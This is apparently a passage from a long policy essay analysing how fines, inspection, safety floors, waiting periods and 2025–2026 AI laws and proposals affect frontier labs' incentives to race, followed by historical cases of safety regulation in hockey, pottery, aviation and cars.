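A fine of 3 therefore works only if the regulator catches more than two in three cheats, while a fine of 10 works if the regulator catches more than one in five. A fine of 2 or less doesn't work even if the regulator catches every cheat.

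Without inspection *d* is zero, and without a penalty *F* is zero. In either case, the labs race as they did before. A weak penalty can leave them worse off without making anyone safer. For example, if the fine is 3 and inspectors catch one cheat in three, both labs still choose speed, and each expects 2 points instead of 3.

A weak penalty is more useful if the labs fear disaster enough to be playing the assurance game, where racing alone is worth only 5. With an expected fine of 1 point for racing, a lab needs to be only one third confident that its rival will hold back, rather than two thirds, for holding back to be worthwhile.

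The penalty also has to grow with the prize. If the value of racing alone rose from 8 to 12, the expected fine would have to exceed 6 to stop a lab from racing ahead of a careful rival, so a fine of 3 would fail even with perfect inspection. A government that can block the offending model has an advantage because blocking takes away the prize itself, so the penalty grows with the stakes.

### What each kind of rule changes

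Proposals for frontier AI combine five kinds of rule, which affect competition differently:

| Rule | What a lab has to do | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure duty | Publish its safety plans and report incidents | Rivals, customers and courts can see carelessness | The prize for going fast |
| Safety floor | Meet a minimum standard of safety work or safeguards | A lab can't get ahead by skimping on safety | The prize for going fast |
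| Speed limit | Keep its progress below a set rate, for example by waiting between models | A lab can't get ahead by exceeding the limit | What the lab does with the extra time |
| Licence | Get approval before it trains or releases a model | A lab has to prove safety before it can collect the prize | The advantage of qualifying first |
| Power to block | Stop if the government objects | A dangerous model earns nothing | Racing with models that the government lets through |

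Disclosure is the weakest deterrent of these, since a lab can be open about going fast and still win. But a duty to report new models promptly could help labs that want to slow down together, by shortening the period of secrecy that undermined pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The reports have to be substantive, though. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory terms.

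A licence and a power to block differ mainly in who has to act first. Under a licence, the lab must show that its model is safe enough, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays safe models along with dangerous ones. If the government only has a power to block, a dangerous model may go ahead before such a regulator has examined it.

### Safety floors in a fast race

A safety floor is an obvious rule to try when a race makes companies careless. Gan tests one that requires every lab to devote a larger share of its compute to safety research but lets each lab choose how much to devote to capability research.

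| Required safety share | Capability share that racing labs choose | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance of catastrophe when a common rule also sets the capability share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent, because the labs respond by going faster.

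Racing harder explains only part of the disappointing result. If the labs kept their capability research at 50 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe under Gan's equations would be about 46 percent. Racing harder therefore adds back about 8 of the 29 percentage points that the safety work would otherwise have removed. Most of the remaining danger comes from how fast the labs were already going, which is why the last column is so much lower.

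The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. In the bottom row, racing labs divide all their compute between capability and safety research and have none left for customers, which no company that needs revenue could keep up for long. Even if labs did speed up that much, the floor would lower the risk by 21 points, slightly more than the 18 points from one lab drastically slowing down alone. On these numbers, a safety floor is worth having, but it can't replace a limit on speed.

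### How much time a waiting period buys

A speed limit can take several forms. Gan's common rule caps the share of compute spent on capability research. Amodei's version makes a new model wait 60 to 90 days before it may help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.

The wait would have to apply to every lab, because a lab that skipped it could start using its new model up to three months before a rival that obeyed. Even if every lab waited, each would have reason to rush its training, because a lab that finishes training a month before another also finishes its wait a month earlier and keeps its lead.

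The wait may also gain less time than it appears to. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. It finds that a 60-day wait after each new AI model would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) by about four months, and that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because labs continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two.

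Adding up the waits would give a more generous figure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes what he calls an optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 60-day waits would total almost a year, but only if research stopped completely during each one. Häggström thinks even that would be the wrong policy and wants the labs to stop.

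Gould and Bostock's figure depends on an untested forecast of how quickly AI will improve itself, but their reason for expecting a short delay seems sound. A lab that can't use its newest model for research can still use the previous one, so a rule that limits only the newest model leaves most of the research workforce in place.

### When a penalty does harm

All of this assumes that speed is harmful, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) works out when it is. Its model resembles the race that volunteers ran for a two-pound prize. A reckless player moves *s* times as fast as a careful one but risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. A player who is reckless throughout has a probability *p* of such a setback.

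When the prize is close and much larger than anything a player earns along the way, two comparisons determine whether a rule is needed:

- **What is best for the players together.** If everyone is reckless, the race ends *s* times sooner, so the prize is worth *s* times as much per round. But each winner keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. Care is better for the group if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.
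- **What players will actually do.** A reckless player wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a reckless one. A careful player wins half against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. Taking the two cases together, recklessness wins three times as much before counting speed and setbacks. Care therefore spreads through the population only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

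If recklessness makes a player 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, players are careful without a rule. Between 33 and 78 percent, they race although they would all be better off being careful, so sanctions help. Below 33 percent, they race and are better off for it, so a sanction that slowed them down would be over-regulation.

The model also includes a mild regulator that takes a round's earnings from any player it catches being reckless. This has almost no effect when the prize is close. In one example, the prize was worth 10,000 and each round was worth 4, and recklessness took over even though the regulator caught half of all reckless rounds. The penalty fails the deterrence condition because losing one round's earnings is trivial compared with losing the prize.

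Heavier sanctions work better, but they can reduce beneficial speed as well as harmful speed. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews later models in which sanctions on all reckless players had this effect. When sanctions applied only to players who had voluntarily promised to be careful and then broke their word, they reduced harmful recklessness without reducing beneficial speed. An antitrust exemption that let labs sign an enforceable contract would work much the same way.

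The warning about over-regulation applies best to ordinary product failures and much less to frontier AI. Han and colleagues count only the welfare of the players in the race. In their model, a setback hurts the reckless player and, in some versions, the other players, but nobody outside the race. Developers might sensibly accept a 30 percent chance of losing their own investment in return for faster progress, but the public would hardly accept a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe for the same benefit. If the model counted harm to outsiders, sanctions would be justified at much lower levels of risk. The warning is therefore a reason to aim strict rules at the most dangerous models.

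### Four proposals from 2026

The main American proposals of 2026 differ most in what happens to a lab that falls short:

| | Who is bound | What triggers it | Who checks | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's five principles | Every frontier AI company | Training, internal use or release of a new frontier model, and serious incidents | Government agencies or testers they license, plus embedded evaluators | Government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
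| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | Labs that adopt the standard | A model reaches the next capability threshold | Not settled | The lab should not go further, but nobody yet has the power to stop it |
| GAAIA, a House discussion draft | Frontier AI companies | New models, safety incidents and regular audits | Private auditors, licensed by a federal agency | Penalties for avoiding an audit, but no clear penalty for weak safeguards |
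| Liccardo's safe harbour | Nobody, since labs choose whether to seek it | A model matches the industry's best practice for a type of risk | A federal agency | The lab gets no protection from liability under state law |

**Amodei's principles** go furthest. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they begin with a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally. Mandatory tests would cover biology, hacking, loss of control and other threats to national security. The other principles are embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

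This plan comes closest to meeting the deterrence condition because embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection and the power to block a model puts the prize at risk. However, a lab that skipped the 60-day wait would escape the main penalty if its model was not dangerous enough to block. Amodei describes the plan as an early outline, and a bill based on it would need a separate penalty for skipping the wait.

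Altman and Brockman's proposal combines a speed limit with a minimum safety standard. OpenAI calls the limits "evolving", meaning they could rise as safety improves and people themselves become more capable.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't said what evidence would be enough to pass. The blogger Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a proposal meant as a starting point, but it does not yet include the game's *d* or *F*.

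The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) is a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It had not been formally introduced when Bullock examined it in July. The bill would require companies to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would license the auditors and could revoke their licences. Bullock argues that these powers matter because auditors paid by the companies would otherwise compete by being lenient.

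The draft's weakness is that it might not require a company to act on an auditor's criticisms. CAISI could punish a company that hired no auditor or withheld its records, but not necessarily one that cooperated fully and then changed nothing. A careless lab could then be certain to be caught (*d* = 1) and still lose nothing (*F* = 0). Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix this.

Bullock calls GAAIA the best federal framework yet proposed but opposes it as written, because for three years it would preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He expects courts to read that phrase broadly. Amodei wants federal law mostly to set minimum standards that states can add to.

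**Liccardo's bill** offers a reward in place of a penalty. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposes that CAISI identify the industry's best safety practices and the models that meet them. Those models would get a safe harbour from liability under state law for the type of risk concerned. CAISI would raise the standard as competitors improved. Liccardo hopes this will lead labs to compete on safety.

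In the game, a reward for care works as well as a fine for speed if it is worth more than 2 points. But a safe harbour is worth only what a lab would otherwise expect to lose in court, which in the earlier insolvency example was a tenth of the expected harm. A safe harbour is therefore likely to work better for privacy breaches and everyday fraud, where labs expect lawsuits, than for catastrophes.

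A safe harbour also weakens the pressure that courts put on labs. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues, contrary to Liccardo, that compliance with AI law should not protect a company from liability. And if the industry's best practice is inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, Liccardo's proposal would reward labs that are careless but less so than their competitors.

### What the regulator would have to know

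All four plans need people who can judge a frontier model, and most of those people work for the labs. GAAIA would give CAISI $100 million a year. Bullock argues that the government should start building expertise at once, because it can't do so in days or months once a crisis has begun. He concedes that the Commerce Department may not make the job a priority, since its secretary has generally been sceptical about AI risk.

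Insiders could fill some of the gaps in officials' knowledge, but GAAIA would protect whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law. It would not protect an employee who warned of a grave but legal danger, so the regulator would be less likely to hear of dangers that Congress had failed to foresee.

Congress is also slow. Liccardo points out that it has been debating how to protect children online since the late 1990s, and Amodei describes political institutions in general as slow. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised a bill, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

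Congress could set the goals and let an agency write and update the details, as GAAIA does, so that the agency could revise its tests without waiting for Congress. Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, so the law would have to state plainly that the agency can penalise weak safeguards.

The hardest problem is measuring danger. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs "above a specified capability level" are developed, so a pacing rule needs a way to tell which models are above that level. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives a single number. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at planning or hacking without making it better at predicting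 ordinary text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss some of the gains that matter most.

Liccardo doubts that tests can settle the question, because developers can't fully explain what their models do and criminals keep finding ways around safeguards. His own plan has the same problem, since CAISI would still have to decide which models were safest. Comparing models may be easier, though, because an examiner can often tell that one lab's safeguards are better than another's without knowing whether either is good enough.

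Poor measurement weakens deterrence in two ways. A regulator may miss a reckless lab, which lowers *d*, and it may also punish a careful one by mistake. If it wrongly fines a careful lab with probability *w*, care is worth *wF* less than before, and the condition becomes

(*d* − *w*)*F* > 2.

Suppose the fine is 3 points and the regulator catches nine reckless labs in ten. With no false alarms, a reckless lab expects to lose 2.7 points, which is enough to stop both labs from racing. If the regulator also fines three careful labs in ten, a reckless lab expects to lose only 1.8 points more than a careful one, and both labs go back to racing. A fine of 4 would restore the incentive to be careful, but a careful lab would then expect to lose 1.2 points in mistaken fines.

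Better inspection is the cheaper remedy. Embedded evaluators who can read a lab's plans and watch its training runs should miss fewer violations and make fewer false accusations, which would make any of these rules work better. They could also start before anyone agrees on the right threshold. *Pacing the Frontier*, now backed by 1,386 employees, said in July that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to pace frontier AI development deliberately. A law passed before those tools exist could require inspection and let the government stop a plainly dangerous model, but it could not set a precise speed limit that inspectors would know how to enforce.

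## Have the rules adopted so far treated competitors equally?

European Union law lets officials inspect frontier labs and order dangerous models off the market. California makes labs disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. The US government has no such statute, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make one lab withdraw its best models. If premise 4 is right, rules like these should have reduced how much a careful lab loses to a careless one.

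None of them limits how fast a lab may develop AI, so the prize for getting ahead remains. They can help only by making carelessness more expensive, and the three laws differ greatly in how much they can charge for it:

| | Main duties apply to | Largest penalty | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
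| California's SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

### Europe's rules for advanced models

Under the AI Act, a company must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", which include large-scale accidents and misuse. For the first year, the Commission could not punish companies that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission explains that it can also make a company restrict, withdraw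 or recall a model.

The fine alone may not deter a lab that expects a large prize. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could owe at most €600 million, which it might willingly pay for a lasting lead. Withdrawal is a stronger threat because the lab would lose the European part of the prize. The maximum fine also differs between competitors. A technology giant with a turnover of €200 billion, most of it from advertising, could owe €6 billion for the same breach, so a lab that sells only AI risks less.

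The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", or private talks with each company, and to use its powers if talks fail. This may suit a field where nobody is sure which precautions are adequate. But a lab can't see what the office has asked of its rivals, so it can't be confident that they face the same demands.

Most of the big American developers have chosen to comply through a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts drew up. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission says that companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Its list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter,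 and Meta announced that it would not sign at all (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025).

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that it does. Refusing therefore gives Meta no legal right to be less careful than OpenAI. In practice, Meta could still get away with being less careful if the AI Office examines companies outside the code less closely than those that signed it.

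The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, mostly concerned other companies. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models began on schedule. But postponing a rule shortly before it takes effect can put careful firms at a disadvantage, even when the rule applies equally to everyone. Firms that had prepared early for the high-risk rules had already spent money that slower competitors could now put off spending.

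### State laws that rely on disclosure

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to publish the results of their assessments. They must also report serious incidents to the state, send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a risk it has found, even a catastrophic one from a model already in use. A company could publish a plan to do almost nothing. The state also has no routine way to check whether companies follow their plans, so it relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, conceded that it "does a little, not enough".

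The law might even put more careful developers at a disadvantage, because it holds each developer to its own published commitments. A lab that promises strict tests breaks the law if it skips one, even if a competitor never promised to run that test. A company can reduce the risk of a violation by publishing a weaker plan, as the law allows. The disadvantage is small, since the $1 million penalty is only 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that faces the full duties and far less for the leading labs.

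xAI's cursory safety framework fits this concern. Bullock sees no realistic way under SB 53 to make the company disclose as much as its competitors typically do. The more open labs give critics and rivals more to work with and get no legal advantage in return. They may still gain with recruits, if Amodei is right about the race to the top.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its AI law. As Salib (2025) describes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, that version covered labs spending at least $100 million on training. They would have had to take "appropriate" precautions against unreasonable risks of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, or face penalties of $10 million to $30 million. The governor and legislature then agreed to bring the law much closer to California's and cut the fines to a tenth or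 less. New York still requires faster reports, within 72 hours of an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. Bullock doubts this will work as it stands, because the state lacks the capacity to stop auditors from competing to be lenient.

### One national standard or many

The Trump administration wants Congress to preempt most state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an order that lets the attorney general sue states over AI laws and ties some federal funding to those laws, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). One complaint in the order was that companies face a "patchwork" of state rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports. An order can't replace state law with a national standard, so the administration also asked for a "uniform Federal policy framework", as Morrison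 Foerster (2025) noted.

A patchwork of state laws adds legal costs, which a large lab can spread over more customers than a small one can. It's less clear that the patchwork favors a careless lab over a careful one of the same size, because a lab that offers the same model nationwide has to satisfy every state whose law covers it, and so do its rivals.

Supporters of preemption also make an argument about democracy. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein worried in 2024 that a big state's rules can in effect govern everyone, even though that state's view of acceptable risk may not represent the country's.

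Salib replied in June 2025 that a patchwork of catastrophic-risk laws was a future problem, because no state had yet passed such a law. If one state passed a good law, he said, others might copy it, and Congress could still step in if they didn't. He seems to have been right so far about this kind of law. Bullock finds the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois "substantially identical". State laws on other subjects, such as child safety and automated decisions, vary much more, so the case for a single standard is stronger there.

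The harder question is whether states should be allowed to exceed a national standard. If they aren't, every lab faces the same requirements, but those requirements may be too weak to matter. In the earlier game, two labs that faced the same trivial fine both chose speed. Brennan, Kak and West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn that a federal law that requires only disclosure and bars states from requiring more could be as harmful as no law. They suspect that the industry would welcome such a law because it would look like regulation but change very little.

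A federal ceiling also makes mistakes harder to correct. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California can revise its law fairly easily, while Congress may take years to update one even when most members agree. Because AI changes in months, a floor looks safer, provided the federal standard is demanding enough that most states don't add to it. However, only the federal government is likely to have the expertise and legal reach to enforce the most technical rules well.

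### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

While Congress debated a national standard, the administration began to intervene directly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The president responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which labs could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing. Sacks praised the order for letting labs comply "without delaying new model releases", according to the National Association of Manufacturers'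 *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*.

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners that defend computer systems. The next day Amodei published his essay asking for a legal power to block dangerous models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

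The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the flaw could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the method revealed only a few minor software weaknesses. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable wrote code to exploit a weakness in only one case, and that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one of Anthropic's own small, older models. Yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

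Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve each partner, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and both versions returned the next day, though at first Mythos went only to approved American organisations. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July after further government testing.

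The delays were similar in length. Users lost access to Fable for nearly 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release. But Anthropic had to take away a product that customers were already using, which probably hurt its reputation as a supplier more than a late launch hurt OpenAI's.

### Licensing without a licence law

The White House denies that it approves models. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bullock, a lawyer, nevertheless calls the June intervention a "de facto licensing regime". Adam Conner makes the fullest case for that description in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. No single step amounts to licensing, but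 a lab that has seen the government shut off a rival's product will hardly treat the next request as voluntary.

The letter to Anthropic was also literally a licence requirement. Export law lets the Commerce Department send a company a letter requiring a licence to export something, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but never to control access to an AI model. The letter's legal basis is uncertain because, as the Harvard Law Review notes, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

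The power to decide case by case can be useful when a new danger appears and Congress hasn't acted. But the earlier deterrence formula implies that even the heaviest penalty gives labs no incentive to be careful if a careful lab is as likely to be punished as a careless one.

The two chances may be too close. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The restrictions on OpenAI are some evidence against a simple vendetta, because they suggest that officials were worried about hacking ability regardless of which company built the model. Even without favouritism, a lab that doesn't know the standard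 can't be sure that more safety work will meet it, and may find it more profitable to win over officials.

Officials also gained influence over sales. According to CNBC's sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration began choosing in July which companies could use new frontier models early, which labs had previously decided themselves. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies at a briefing that month that the framework exempted open-weight models, though they were considering whether to include them. With that exemption, a lab could avoid the review by letting anyone download its model, which also makes the model impossible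 to recall.

Anthropic and Conner both accept that government may sometimes need to block a model, but they object to the procedure and want a statute with clear standards. Conner would add public disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court. Those protections would help outsiders see whether officials were treating similar models alike.

### Signs of an effect

There may not yet be a study of whether these rules have changed how long labs test their models, when they release them or how much they spend on safety. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the EU has had the power to fine for four months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Researchers will also struggle to separate the effects of the laws from those of the Hugging Face break-in and the White House Accord, which came in the same year.

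The federal interventions had the clearest observable effects. They delayed one model, interrupted access to another, and changed some safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power.

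Anthropic's filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If OpenAI and Google don't have to block the same requests, some of Anthropic's customers will have a reason to switch to them.

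## When have safety rules made care affordable in other industries?

The AI rules of 2025 and 2026 are too new to show whether a common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Other industries have had such rules for decades, and in a few of them the competitors themselves asked for the rules.

### Hockey players and pottery firms

In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick fractured the skull of Ted Green of the Boston Bruins. Most professionals then played without helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a player who told Newsweek that this was foolish, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". The player added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) claims that players almost always favour a helmet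 rule in secret ballots, but Schelling's own evidence is this player's remark rather than a vote.

Suppose a helmet is worth 1 point in safety, but a player without one takes 2 points from an opponent who wears one, because he sees and moves better. Everyone gets 0 if nobody wears a helmet and 1 if everybody does. But a player who is the only one wearing a helmet gets −1, and a player who is the only one without a helmet gets 2. The players face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two labs, except that it involves a whole league.

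A player who wears a helmet is better off than he would be in a league with no helmets if more than half of his opponents wear them too, although he would do better still by taking his off. Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members can gain by holding back even when no one else does. If *k* is the whole league, a rule has to cover everyone to help, but if *k* is smaller, a rule that misses a few competitors can still leave the careful ones better off than no rule would.

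The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for new players. About 70 percent of players already wore one by then, so most of the change happened without a rule. Newsweek had listed vanity, fear of ridicule and fear of playing worse among players' reasons for not wearing helmets. Ridicule fades as more people wear them. Schelling points out that the temptation to stay out of a group can shrink as the group grows. Where it shrinks enough, the situation is more like the assurance game, and care can spread without a rule.

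About 11,000 children and young people worked in the potteries of Staffordshire, in the English Midlands, in the early 1860s, according to a speech by Lord Shaftesbury in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. They usually worked twelve hours a day, and sometimes longer. Small boys carried wet clay into drying rooms as hot as 148°F (64°C).

Twenty-six of the main pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government for a law. Marx found their petition in the Children's Employment Commission's *First report of the Commissioners* and used it in *Capital Volume One* to show that competition stopped even willing employers from shortening children's hours. The firms wrote that they could not prevent the evils "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers", since only some employers would consent. Marx dates the petition to early 1863, but it may be older, because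 the firms also asked the government to appoint a commission, and the commission was at work by 1862.

The magazine Once a Week reported in September 1863 that the firms, besides facing competition, could not control their own workmen, who directed the boys. A potter might stay away on Monday and Tuesday, then keep his boys at work through Friday night to catch up. The law would give the owners authority over their workforce as well as protection from their rivals.

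The owners also disputed the bill's details. It applied the Factory Acts, which let children work half days from the age of eight if they also went to school. Many owners wanted to ban work before the age of ten and follow the rules for mines instead. Charles Adderley, who represented the district in Parliament, supported the half-day system and called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad", according to Hansard.

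Parliament passed the law in 1864. Manufacturers had said that parts of it were technically impossible to follow, but Marx reports that their objections disappeared within sixteen months. Firms adopted a faster way to prepare clay and built stoves that ran cooler and burned less fuel. Costs did not rise, and exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average of the previous three years. The export figure is weak evidence, because the American Civil War, which had disrupted an important market for English pottery, ended that year. Marx also thought the Factory Acts hastened the decline of small employers, who could not afford the new equipment.

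Marx gives an example of what could happen without a law. In 1871, cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten their hours for a while. The richer firms used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones, which then offered their workers money to campaign for a legal nine-hour day.

### Aviation after 1926

Airlines wanted regulation mainly because people were afraid to fly. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes a new industry that had poor aircraft, few airports and no liability insurance, and that the public distrusted. An airline that spent more on safety could not easily prove it to passengers, and a crash by any airline probably frightened customers away from all of them.

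Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs thinks this was not quite accurate. Aircraft makers distrusted each other and often could not agree on what to ask for. Defenders of states' rights opposed a federal law, and some members of Congress worried about the cost of airports or landowners' rights to the air above their property.

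The Air Commerce Act required the government to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a biography of the first federal air regulator, mechanics needed licences too, and failing to apply on time could bring a $500 fine. In return, the government lit the main air routes with beacons and later marked them by radio, which no airline could have afforded to do for its competitors.

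Nobody can properly compare safety before and after the Act, because the government began publishing accident statistics only in 1927. The early figures are encouraging but erratic. Time reported that scheduled flights had about one death per 1.06 million passenger-miles in the second half of 1929. Six months later, the figure was one per 2.82 million, according to Time's *1.66% Safer*. Sightseeing, instruction and other flying stayed at roughly one death per 360,000 miles, so whatever made the airlines safer did not make other flying safer.

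Airline travel became 39 times as safe in about half a century. A study of airlines worldwide found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22 (summarised by MIT News). Serious accidents still happen, such as the collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed more than 60 people (Fortune, 2025).

Critics can fairly say that jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts account for much of this improvement, and that airlines would have bought them anyway. But what happened after deregulation suggests that the safety rules mattered. In 1978 Congress stopped controlling airline fares and routes but kept safety regulation, as Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers* (2022) notes. Airlines then competed much harder on price, and premise 1 implies that this should have tempted them to skimp on safety. Instead, deaths per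 100 million aircraft-miles fell from about 5 in 1970 and 1975 to an average of 1.7 in the 1990s, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because competition increased while safety regulation stayed in place.

The main weakness of the 1926 system was that the same department promoted aviation, regulated it and investigated its accidents. After a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, Congress criticised the department's performance. Congress eventually gave investigations to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, and in the 1970s made it fully independent of the transport department, so its investigators can blame a regulator without implicating their own agency.

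### Car safety after 1966

Ford tried to sell safety in 1956, with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to protect the driver's chest. It offered seat belts and a padded dashboard at extra cost. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell, although many buyers had paid for the padded dashboard. Carmakers kept competing mostly on style, power and price.

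Unlike the potters and the airlines, carmakers did not ask for a rule. Pressure came from doctors, senators and above all the lawyer Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused manufacturers of ignoring known dangers. General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 without a vote against it. Within two years, new cars had to have seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash and brakes with a backup circuit.

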